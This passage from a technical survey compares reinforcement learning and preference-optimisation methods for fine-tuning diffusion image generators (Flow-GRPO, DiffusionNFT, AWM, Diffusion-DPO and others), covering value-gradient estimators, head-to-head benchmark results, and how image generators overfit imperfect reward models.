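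Lee and colleagues also redesigned VGG-Flow, a backpropagation method that computes the reward gradient at one-step estimates of the finished image. Their version computes the gradient at the finished image itself, applies it unchanged at every noisy step, and gives noisier steps more weight. HPSv2.1 scores rose much faster, and the new weighting alone did not explain the gain. The new gradient estimate is still biased because it ignores how a change at a noisy step alters the finished image. VGG-Flow already had a second network to correct its original bias, but Lee and colleagues found that this network's output was close to zero and that removing it did little harm.

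### The path-space analysis: from random draws to re-noised images

In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from Flow-GRPO's policy gradient and make the steps very small. A whole denoising path then has no usable probability of its own, but the ratio of its probabilities under two models with the same noise schedule has an explicit formula. The resulting gradient contains the advantage multiplied by all the random draws along the path.

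Their main theorem replaces each draw with its average effect on the reward, which is the value gradient. As long as the model stays close to the one that generated the images, the expected update does not change, but the noise from the draws disappears. What remains is to estimate the value gradient. Under the memoryless schedule of Adjoint Matching, an exact sampler retraces the forward process in reverse, and Bayes' rule gives

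∇V_t = −[(1 − t)/t] · E[ A · (v − v_old) | x_t ].

Here A is the image's advantage. As in DiffusionNFT, v is the velocity target and v_old is the sampling model's prediction. AWM and DiffusionNFT both estimate this average from a single re-noised image.

In the pixel example, the velocity target is −1.5 for the bright pixel and 0.5 for the dark one, v_old is −0.5, and the rewards minus their mean are 0.3 and −0.3. Either pixel gives exactly the right value gradient of 0.3. A policy gradient with steps of 0.1 gives about 0.3 on average, but a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.6. Real images have far more than two possible outcomes, so an estimate from one re-noised image is also noisy, though less noisy than the policy gradient estimate.

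Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. Across four prompts, with 128 denoising paths each, the random-draw estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the re-noised one. Bias accounted for less than 2% of the squared error. But they used 40 steps, and the variance of a single draw grows in proportion to the number of steps. The gap at each step would probably be smaller with the ten steps common in training.

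### Why lower variance was not enough

The better estimate did not improve training by itself. With the weights that the derivation prescribes, the loss for a re-noised image is

[(1 − t)/t] · A · ‖v_θ − v‖²,

which is AWM's loss with an extra factor in front. That factor is 1 at t = 0.5 but 49 at t = 0.02, so nearly clean images dominate the update. Training with this loss was unstable and eventually failed. Removing the factor, as AWM does, made training much faster than with random draws.

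Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed gap between Flow-GRPO and the forward-process methods to variance reduction. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that lower variance helps once the weights have also changed. They propose bounding the size of the update at every noise level, which is sensible, but they inferred this rule from methods that already worked.

They also reduce the variance further by using the whole group. For a given x_t, their estimator averages A · (v − v_old) over all the images for the prompt, with image i weighted by

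exp( −‖x_t − (1 − t)x_0^i‖² / (2h t²) ).

The weight is large when the forward process could easily have turned image i into x_t. With h = 1 the estimate is unbiased under the same assumptions, and its measured variance was 67.5% lower than with a single image. But in a latent with 65,536 coordinates, these weights change abruptly from one step to the next. So for training, Xu, Zhang and colleagues set h to about 33, which smooths the weights but brings back some variance and bias, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

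The full recipe gives the reward term more weight at noisy steps and pulls the model towards its previous version more strongly at clean ones. One passage of the paper swaps the two weights, but its main table and ablations use the weighting described here. The recipe trained about twice as fast as AWM and three times as fast as DiffusionNFT on text rendering, and performed comparably to both on PickScore and GenEval. It was about four times as fast as DiffusionNFT on Qwen-Image, with the preference model HPSv3 as the reward.

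An ablation with PickScore tested the recipe's parts. DiffusionNFT without its moving-average stabiliser failed after 60 GPU hours. Swapping in the group estimator made it more stable but hurt its performance. Adding the new weights brought it to 23.52 in 60 hours, while the original DiffusionNFT reached 23.38 in 160. The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, because over three random seeds the recipe averaged 23.56 after 72 hours, against 23.22 for DiffusionNFT, with standard deviations below 0.02.

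### Estimating the value gradient by regression

The value gradient has another form that makes the role of finished images easier to see:

∇V_t = [(1 − t)/t²] · Cov(r, x_0 | x_t).

The covariance is large where a brighter pixel tends to come with a higher reward. In the pixel example, the covariance is 0.15 and the factor is 2, so their product is again 0.3. The shared direction in DiffusionART is a cruder version of this covariance, computed over all the images for a prompt instead of only those that could have been noised to produce x_t.

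Wang and Pang fit a regression instead. They subtract a baseline image and a baseline reward from each sample, then look for the direction in image space that best predicts the reward differences. A penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression) keeps the fit stable. Regression divides the covariance by the variance of the images, so the pixel example gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, the reward gained by going from dark to bright. Without this division, directions where the images vary a lot would dominate.

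After 200 updates, the direction fitted by regression on finished images had an average cosine of 0.107 with the real gradient of PickScore through the sampler, compared with 0.009 for regression on noisy images. The better direction is still about 84 degrees from the true one, but two random directions in 65,536 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.004, so 0.107 is a usable signal.

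Propagating the fitted direction back through the denoising chain, as the exact calculation requires, more than doubled the computation per update. After the same number of updates, PickScore was 23.18, compared with 23.48 without this step.

The best source of comparisons depends on the reward. For PickScore, small random changes along one denoising path worked better than images from separate starting noises, scoring 23.78 against 23.18 after 112 GPU hours. For GenEval, separate starting noises worked better. Small changes rarely alter an object count, so the regression needs images that differ more widely.

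On identical hardware, Wang and Pang's method reached preset reward levels 2.1 to 6.7 times faster than their own run of DiffusionNFT. Their model, trained jointly on five rewards for 404 GPU hours, matched or beat the published DiffusionNFT model on seven of eight measures. They estimated from DiffusionNFT's time per iteration that it needed at least 2,000 GPU hours.

### Is DiffusionNFT a special case?

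The table shows which methods each analysis includes.

| Method | Estimate of the value gradient | Reward Score Matching | Path-space analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward slope at a one-step estimate | Yes | No |
| DRaFT | Reward slope through the sampler | Yes | No |
| Adjoint Matching | Reward slope carried back through the reference model | Yes | No |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Advantage times random draw | Yes | Yes |
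| AWM | Advantage times re-noised velocity error | No | Yes |
| DiffusionNFT | Advantage times re-noised velocity error | Related, not exact | Yes |
| Diffusion-DPO | None | No | No |

Lee and colleagues write DiffusionNFT's loss in the same two-part form as Choi and colleagues. They classify it as reward-weighted regression, which only approximates the KL-penalised objective, and suggest that this approximation may be why it needs a slowly moving sampling model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues recover the same loss exactly, but they need several assumptions to do so:

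- The sampler exactly reverses the forward process, so that re-noised images have the same distribution as the noisy images on the original paths.
- v_old equals the average velocity target over the model's own images.
- The new model stays so close to the old one that the ratio of path probabilities is about 1.
- The value is the ordinary expected advantage under the sampling model, not the soft value.
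- The weights at each noise level are free choices, not the ones that the derivation gives.

The choice of value explains much of the disagreement. If the other assumptions hold, a DiffusionNFT update follows an estimate of the current model's ordinary value gradient, so it is reasonable to call DiffusionNFT a policy-gradient method. This does not show that it regresses towards the soft-value target in Reward Score Matching. Without a reference model in the loss, it does not stop at a tilted distribution. The assumption about v_old also fails in practice, as Wan and colleagues showed with DiffusionART.

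In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile policy gradients with reward-weighted regression by deriving both from one control problem. They state that the regression keeps the correct optimum under a KL penalty. But that penalty determines the weights in their regression, while DiffusionNFT uses a clipped linear advantage, so their guarantee does not automatically extend to DiffusionNFT.

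### Where Diffusion-DPO fits

DPO's ideal optimum is also a reward-tilted distribution, for the reward that best explains the votes. However, Lee and colleagues say that their framework does not cover offline preference methods such as DPO, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues place these methods in a different feedback regime.

The updates look alike too. Differentiating the Diffusion-DPO loss gives

B · σ(−u) · ∇( ‖v_θ − v^w‖² − ‖v_θ − v^l‖² ),

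where u is the current margin and v^w and v^l are the velocity targets of the winner and loser. AWM would make the same update for a group of two images with advantages of +Bσ(−u) and −Bσ(−u). Diffusion-DPO's advantages shrink as the margin grows, from half of B at u = 0 to 0.7% of B at u = 5. The reference model affects the update only through this margin.

AWM's average approximates a value gradient because the images come from the current model. Diffusion-DPO uses stored pairs, whose average velocity target at x_t has no particular relation to the model's own prediction. Its update therefore does not estimate the value gradient of the model in training. The bound and the forward noising in Diffusion-DPO's derivation may also move the optimum away from the ideal one.

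### The same optimum, different trained models

Two methods with the same optimum can still produce different models, because training stops long before either reaches it. Their gradient estimates are reliable at different noise levels, so they learn different aspects of the image first. A method that relies on reward gradients at late denoising steps will mostly change texture and colour, while a policy gradient weighted towards noisy steps will mostly change layout. The resulting images may therefore be very different even if both methods stop at the same reward.

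The families also differ in which images they can discover. Suppose the reference model draws a correct bakery sign once in a million attempts, and that this sign earns a reward of 0.8 while everything else the model draws earns 0.2. At β = 0.04, tilting multiplies the relative odds of the correct sign by e^15, about 3.3 million, so the optimal model would draw it 77% of the time. An online method that samples 24 images for this prompt in each of 1,000 rounds has about a 2% chance of ever sampling the correct sign, unless training on other images makes it more likely. Reward backpropagation could reach the sign without ever sampling it, but only if the reward keeps rising along the path to it. Diffusion-DPO could learn it if someone had collected a preference pair that included it.

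## Head-to-head tests on the same model

Most of these methods follow an estimate of the value gradient, but that does not settle which improves a model most for a given amount of computation. The best evidence comes from experiments in which one team applies several methods to the same starting model, using the same prompts and reward.

### Flow-GRPO against fine-tuning, reward weighting and DPO

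Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with three simpler ways to learn from groups of images, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Every method generates the same number of images per prompt and scores them. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the best image alone. Reward-weighted regression trains on all of them, with larger weights for higher rewards. DPO takes the best image as the winner and the worst as the loser. In the bakery example, supervised fine-tuning would train only on image D, and DPO would use D and A but not B and C.

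Each alternative has an offline version, in which the original model generates all the images, and an online version, which switches to the latest model every 40 training steps.

Flow-GRPO scored well above the other methods on both PickScore and GenEval, and online DPO came second. DPO and supervised fine-tuning improved during training, but reward weighting did not, which fits its poor result in the ReFL experiments.

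This is reasonable evidence that Flow-GRPO beats these particular baselines, but weaker evidence that policy gradients beat preference optimisation in general. Liu and colleagues show only learning curves, with no table of final scores, and don't mention repeated runs. The only baseline tuning they describe is a search over β for online DPO, where very small values made training collapse. They say that the methods differ only in the update rule, but online DPO's images could come from a model up to 40 steps old, while Flow-GRPO draws fresh images every round. Online DPO also used only one pair from each group, although 24 images (Flow-GRPO's usual group size) form 276 pairs. Using more of them might have closed part of the gap. However, several of the same researchers had developed this flow-matching version of DPO, so they presumably knew how to run it.

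### TreeGRPO and its re-implemented baselines

*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) compares four policy-gradient methods. The paper's own method extends the idea of branching from a shared noisy image. All the images in a tree start from the same noise and follow the ODE sampler, except during a short run of SDE steps. At each SDE step, every noisy image branches into three, so three steps give 27 finished images.

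The tree saves computation because its branches share their early steps. Branches from the same noisy image also share one velocity prediction, so training on all 39 branches takes only 13 predictions.

Each finished image gets the usual group advantage. An earlier branch gets the average advantage of the images it led to, weighted by the probability of each continuation. Suppose bakery images A and B came from one early branch, C and D came from another, and all the continuations were equally likely. The early branches would get advantages of about −0.9 and 0.9, while the final steps for each image would keep that image's own advantage.

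Ding and Ye re-implemented DDPO, DanceGRPO and MixGRPO and trained every method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 250 epochs. All runs used HPSv2.1 as the reward, ten denoising steps per image, and the same learning rate and random seed. The scores below are for 3,200 held-out prompts.

| Method | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.273 | 0.89 | 5.95 | 0.400 |
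| DDPO | 166 | 0.276 | 1.01 | 5.95 | 0.390 |
| DanceGRPO | 174 | 0.356 | 1.37 | 6.31 | 0.377 |
| MixGRPO | 145 | 0.365 | 1.23 | 6.43 | 0.361 |
| TreeGRPO | 72 | 0.374 | 1.33 | 6.51 | 0.370 |

TreeGRPO ran iterations 2.4 times as fast as DanceGRPO and had the highest training reward and aesthetic score. DanceGRPO did better on ImageReward and CLIP. The scores split the same way when Ding and Ye gave CLIP 20% of the weight in the reward, and even then every method lowered the CLIP score.

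The sampling budget here is equal only in steps per image, which is ten for every method. Ding and Ye do not report the baselines' group sizes (images per prompt), and their own tests suggest that group size matters a lot. TreeGRPO reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.327 with 8 images per prompt, 0.374 with 27 and 0.382 with 64. With 8 images, it would have ranked below DanceGRPO. DDPO barely moved from its starting score, so the shared settings may not have suited it. With one seed per method, the gap of 0.009 between TreeGRPO and MixGRPO could be due to chance.

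### Separating the loss from the likelihood estimate

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, tried to find out which part of an RL method matters most. They estimated the log-probability of an image in two ways. The trajectory estimate uses the SDE steps, much as Flow-GRPO does. The other, based on a standard bound on the likelihood called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), uses the denoising error on re-noised images, as AWM does:

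log p_θ(x_0|c) ≈ −E[ w(t) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v‖² ] + constant,

where w(t) is a weight for each noise level. A policy gradient with the ELBO estimate is therefore a form of forward-process RL.

They also compared four losses:

- GRPO clips the probability ratio and divides advantages by their standard deviation.
- Exact policy gradient (EPG) does neither.
- Proximal exact policy gradient (PEPG) adds a penalty for moving away from the model that drew the images.
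- Proximal advantage regression (PAR) trains the log of the probability ratio to match a scaled advantage. If image D's scaled advantage is 0.3, PAR tries to make D about 1.35 times as likely.

With exact likelihoods, EPG, PEPG and PAR all have the reward-tilted distribution as their optimum. For PEPG and PAR, each ideal round multiplies the remaining log-probability gap to that optimum by 1/(1 + η). With the published η of 0.0001, 360 ideal rounds would close only about 3.5% of the initial gap. The theorem therefore gives the direction of training but is little help in predicting the model that training produces.

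All runs started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512 pixels and used GenEval as the only reward. Most settings came from DiffusionNFT, including 24 images for each of 48 prompts per round.

| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Trajectory | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Trajectory | SDE with CFG | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
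| EPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 | 1.03 |

With the ELBO estimate and an ODE sampler, all four losses scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on GenEval. Three repeated runs gave 0.95 ± 0.01 for PEPG and 0.96 ± 0.00 for PAR. This supports the study's conclusion that the choice of loss is secondary, at least for this model and reward.

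The table provides less support for the claim that the likelihood estimate is the dominant factor. Only one pair of rows differs in the estimate and in no other listed setting. Both rows use EPG with an SDE sampler and no CFG, and the trajectory estimate scored slightly higher on GenEval (0.92 against 0.90). With the ELBO estimate and an SDE sampler, changing the loss from EPG to PEPG raised GenEval by six points, although the PEPG run also made twice as many updates per round. The trajectory estimate appears only with EPG, so the table cannot show whether it would do as well with the other losses.

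The stronger argument for the ELBO estimate is speed. With an ODE sampler, PEPG took 90.0 ± 4.5 GPU-hours to reach 0.95 on GenEval, and PAR took 101.7 ± 9.6, each over three runs on H100s. Flow-GRPO took 423 GPU-hours. EPG with the trajectory estimate took 750.3 ± 69.2 and is listed with a score of 0.93. Choi, Zhu and colleagues also report that their method was twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT.

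Most of this speed-up depends on the sampler. The ELBO method was 4.68 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with an ODE sampler, but only 1.24 times as fast with an SDE sampler. The ELBO method needs clean images to re-noise, which took 40 steps with the SDE sampler but only 10 with the ODE sampler, whereas Flow-GRPO can use rough ten-step SDE images. The ELBO estimate reduces the number of prompts needed, but much of its practical value comes from allowing the fast ODE sampler.

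The choice of weight w(t) also mattered. A constant weight and DiffusionNFT's adaptive weight both worked, but the factor (1 − t)/t from the theory of likelihood bounds performed poorly, as it did in the path-space experiments. Estimating the error at one noise level per image worked about as well as averaging over all noise levels.

### FewStepRL: three families on few-step generators

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) implements methods from three families in one code base, with shared code for sampling, rewards and evaluation. It uses them to train few-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the video generator Wan2.1.

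Most losses in this field assume that the network predicts the velocity at one moment, but these few-step models predict the average velocity over an interval. Suppose a pixel's velocity falls steadily from 1.0 at t = 1 to 0.2 at t = 0. A one-step model should predict the average, 0.6, whereas the losses of AWM and DiffusionNFT need the velocity at t = 1, which is 1.0. If u is the average velocity from time t down to time r, then

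v = u + (t − r) · du/dt,

where the derivative follows the pixel along its path. Here it is 0.4, so v = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Lin and colleagues used this formula in some versions and trained a second network to estimate v in others. For Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT alike, the adapted method reached a higher score on GenEval2, a newer composition benchmark, than the original loss applied without changes.

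The best family of methods depended on the reward. When the reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute, methods that used the gradient worked best, and ReFL alone was a strong baseline. OCR accuracy has no usable gradient, so only the other methods applied. Among these, DiffusionNFT-style methods generally reached high rewards in relatively few iterations, although each iteration sometimes took more compute. The versions with a second network ran faster per iteration on images but slower on video, and their scores often dropped more on held-out measures.

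The ReFL in this comparison is a stand-in for the original that moves the old model's clean image one step up the reward gradient, then trains the network to predict the shifted image. A few-step model also suits ReFL unusually well because it learns to produce a finished image directly. That probably avoids much of the blur that makes ReFL's estimates unreliable at high noise, so ReFL's advantage may not carry over to ordinary generators.

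### Flow-Factory: reproducing three methods in common code

Ping, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Factory*, built a code base that keeps the model, algorithm and reward separate, so a user can switch algorithms by changing one setting. They trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM, and the reward rose consistently for all three. They report that each method matched its reference implementation after a similar number of steps.

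This shows the gains do not depend on the original developers' code. It does not show which method is better, because the paper gives reward curves without final scores or repeated runs, and PickScore is both the training reward and the only measure plotted.

Computing the text embeddings once before training, instead of at every step, cut the time per step from 144 to 83 seconds. This 1.74× speed-up required no change to the algorithm, so a similar difference in speed between methods implemented in separate code bases may have nothing to do with the methods.

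### What else differs between the runs

Guidance can matter as much as the choice of method. In the design-space study, adding CFG to EPG with the trajectory estimate raised GenEval from 0.92 to 0.95 and PickScore from 21.39 to 22.48. Guidance at test time is another variable. Choi, Zhu and colleagues used CFG when measuring GenEval and OCR accuracy, even for models trained without it.

Training length varied even more. According to their settings, the full Flow-GRPO run on GenEval used about 197,000 prompts, counting repeats, compared with 24,000 for DiffusionNFT, 17,000 for PEPG and 14,000 for AWM. AWM scored 0.89 in this comparison, while its developers reached 0.985. The GRPO loss with the ELBO estimate is very similar to AWM but scored 0.94 in the same study, so much of the five-point gap between them may come from training length and the weighting of noise levels.

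The reward can also differ between runs that seem to share a task. For text rendering, Choi, Zhu and colleagues trained PEPG on OCR accuracy plus three preference scores, but the published Flow-GRPO model was trained on OCR accuracy alone, so PEPG's higher PickScore (22.93 against 22.41) is unsurprising. Resolution is less of a problem for the aligned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which used 512 × 512 pixels in both this study and the Flow-GRPO experiments. But the design-space study tested SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 1,024 × 1,024, so its comparisons with those models mix the effects of alignment and resolution.

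Scores with the same name do not always match across papers. Before alignment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a CLIP score of 0.285 with guidance in the design-space study and 0.400 in the TreeGRPO experiments. Different test prompts or scoring code could explain the difference, and either would make it unsafe to combine the two tables.

Scores from single runs are also uncertain. PAR with an ODE sampler scored 0.300 on HPSv2.1 in the main experiment, but averaged 0.263 ± 0.009 over three runs. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

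Finally, researchers usually test their own method against baselines they know less well. DiffusionNFT scored 0.98 on GenEval in its developers' tests and 0.95 in the design-space study. Such differences can arise without bad faith, because a team naturally spends more time tuning its own method. Flow-Factory is the exception among these tests, since its developers invented none of the three methods they reproduced.

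### Which families have had a fair test

The table includes tests in which one team applied at least two families to the same starting model with the same reward. An empty cell means the test did not include that family. In the first row, DDPO stands in for group-based RL because it is that family's direct forerunner.

| Test | Reward backpropagation | Preference optimisation | Group-based RL | Forward-process RL |
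|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5: time to an HPSv2 score of 0.28 (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | 48 minutes | | About 23 hours (DDPO) | |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: rank on PickScore and GenEval (Liu and colleagues) | | Second (online DPO) | First (Flow-GRPO) | |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: GenEval with EPG, SDE sampler, no CFG (Choi, Zhu and colleagues) | | | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Few-step Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: differentiable rewards (Lin and colleagues) | Most effective | | Less effective | Less effective |
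| Few-step Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: OCR accuracy (Lin and colleagues) | | | Generally slower to high reward | DiffusionNFT generally fastest, by iterations |

The comparison between group-based and forward-process RL has the best evidence, because the design-space study, FewStepRL and DiffusionNFT's own tests without CFG all test the two against each other. Forward-process methods usually learn faster, but their final scores are only slightly better, or no better, when both train for long enough.

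The early comparisons of reward backpropagation with DDPO used older models and an older policy-gradient method. FewStepRL is the only paper in this report that directly compares reward gradients with forward-process RL, and it uses distilled generators and a modified ReFL.

Preference optimisation is the least well tested of the four families. Its main test against group-based RL is in the Flow-GRPO appendix. LaSRO's comparison with Diffusion-DPO covers only one- and two-step generators. None of these studies tests preference optimisation against DiffusionNFT or AWM, and none covers all four families. A four-way test would need a differentiable reward such as PickScore, so it could not directly measure which family learns best from non-differentiable rewards such as an object counter or a text reader.

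## Reward hacking in each family

In reward hacking, the training reward keeps rising while the image quality it is meant to measure falls. A method can therefore win a head-to-head test on scores without producing better images. All four families are vulnerable because every reward is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, but they exploit a reward's flaws in different ways.

### What hacked images look like

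The flaws depend on the reward. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on several rewards. With HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160, while the score was still rising. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that gives each image an overall score, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

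Rewarding a model for accurate text can make it neglect the rest of the image. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a training run that optimised OCR accuracy and ended up producing plain lettering on flat backgrounds. Given the bakery prompt, such a model would spell OPEN correctly but omit the bakery.

Reward hacking does not show up in the training score, so researchers compare images generated from the same prompts throughout training and score them with metrics not used in training. They can also track how far the model has moved from the original. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a large and unstable KL divergence usually went together with severe hacking.

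Held-out scores can fail to reveal reward hacking if they resemble the training reward. In the HPSv2 run, GenEval fell from 62.9% to 59.3%, but PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. Preference models learn from similar human choices, so they probably share some of HPSv2's bias towards vivid colour, which GenEval avoids by counting objects.

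### One generator, several rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards by training the same generator, Janus-Pro, on each in turn. Janus-Pro produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, and is not a diffusion model. The study is therefore evidence about rewards, not about the four families.

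Hong and colleagues used three rewards. HPS is the preference model described in earlier sections. GDino (Grounding DINO) is an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores throughout.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
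|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic | Object and prompt match | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| GDino | GDino | Preference, aesthetic, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | Preference, aesthetic, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and GDino | Both, moderately | None consistently | Still oversaturated |

PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt match) did not rise consistently in any run. The HPS run's scores also began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

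The same kind of flaw appeared under every reward, with images containing bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from a single prompt, and human judges had labelled one image clean and the other flawed. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the clean image higher.

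| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

GDino and ORM usually give both images the same score, so training on them does nothing to discourage a bent racket. The aesthetic scorer is biased towards the flawed image, scoring it higher in 58% of pairs. HPS does little better than chance. A defence that handles a scorer's failure to detect flaws may do little about a bias towards them, and vice versa.

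### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is an extra reward for images without such flaws. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is

p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)],

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Nobody trains the model's weights. An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question instead, using about 200 labelled images. It finds images that the current question gets wrong, asks a language model to explain the mistakes and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that predict the labels best.

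ArtifactReward ranked 161 of the 202 pairs correctly and 39 incorrectly. Hong and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on each reward, with and without ArtifactReward. GPT-4o judged the images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. In the next table, each arrow runs from the result with the reward alone to the result with ArtifactReward added.

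| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Realism improved under every reward. The HPS run lost some of its aesthetic score, as one would expect if part of that score came from exaggerated colour. Realism also rose, from 0.59 to 0.65, with a mixture of four rewards from an earlier method, T2I-R1, so adding more rewards does not help much if they all fail to detect the same flaw.

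Training with HPS alone made the 7-billion-parameter model less realistic but raised the 1-billion-parameter model's realism from 0.36 to 0.45. This matches the DanceGRPO experiments, where HPSv2.1 alone helped the weaker generator and harmed the stronger one.

The evidence for ArtifactReward is incomplete because GPT-4o, like Qwen, is a vision-language model and may miss the same flaws. ArtifactReward also scores the flawed image higher in about a fifth of the pairs, and a longer training run might lead the generator to produce more images of that kind.

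### Reward backpropagation: following the errors in the slope

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary images and still have a misleading gradient. Suppose real quality rises steadily by 0.3 as a pixel's value x goes from 0 to 1, and the reward model adds an error of 0.01 × sin(100x). The error never exceeds 0.01, so it hardly affects the ranking of two clearly different images. But the error's slope ranges from −1 to 1, while the slope of real quality is 0.3, so the reward model's gradient points towards worse images at many values of x.

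Policy gradients are less exposed to such an error because they compare the scores of whole images. For pixels at 0 and 1, the difference in score is 0.3, give or take 0.02. Hong and colleagues note a similar explanation from Yinan Zhang and colleagues, who hypothesised in 2024 that direct access to the reward's gradient makes ReFL and DRaFT easier to hack.

Evidence from human evaluations is mixed. In the SRPO experiments, annotators gave fewer top grades to images from FLUX.1-dev trained with ReFL or DRaFT-LV than to images from the original model. In another study, people preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's. The two studies used different generators and amounts of training, and neither compared the families at the same training reward, as a test of Zhang's hypothesis would require.

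### Preference optimisation: learning the biases in the pairs

Diffusion-DPO has no reward model to query, so it cannot search for images that one scores too highly. It can still learn a bias from its preference pairs and exaggerate it, even if every vote is sincere. Suppose people choose the more vivid of two otherwise equal images 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With β = 0.1, the ideal DPO optimum multiplies the odds of a vivid image by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A generator that produced vivid and muted images equally often before training would then produce vivid ones 98% of the time.

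Reward hacking is harder to detect in preference optimisation than in RL, because there is no training reward to compare with a held-out one, and the loss does not reliably indicate it.

Preference optimisation becomes vulnerable to reward hacking again when it uses an automatic scorer. SPO does well on PickScore and poorly on CLIP, which is the pattern reward hacking would produce, although people still slightly preferred its images to Diffusion-DPO's. None of the defences below was designed for preference pairs, and the most direct remedy is probably to clean the pairs, as in the MCDPO experiments with conflicting votes.

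### Group-based RL: enlarging small differences

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 give the same advantages as the bakery rewards. If the scorer wrongly adds 0.001 to one image's reward, that image's advantage changes by less than 0.005 in the bakery group but by 0.2 to 0.7 in the group with closely spaced rewards, depending on the image. Wang and colleagues call this effect an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking.

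Random errors of this size would only slow training, because they cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias adds up. If eight images for a prompt are equally good and differ mainly in saturation, even a slight bias towards saturated colour determines their ranking, and normalisation scales the small score differences up to a full-strength training signal. Consistent with this, HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and the HPSv2 run failed earlier.

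Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. It uses UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that compares two images at a time. With eight images per prompt, this model makes 28 comparisons, and an image that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 5/7. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in Flow-GRPO.

Wang and colleagues also converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates, to separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. They tested the models on GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge.

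| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. Their example images support this, because win rates computed from the old scores already reduced the drift towards dark pictures. On UniGenBench, however, the change of judge appears to matter more. Converting the old scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and switching to a judge that compares images directly added another 5.1.

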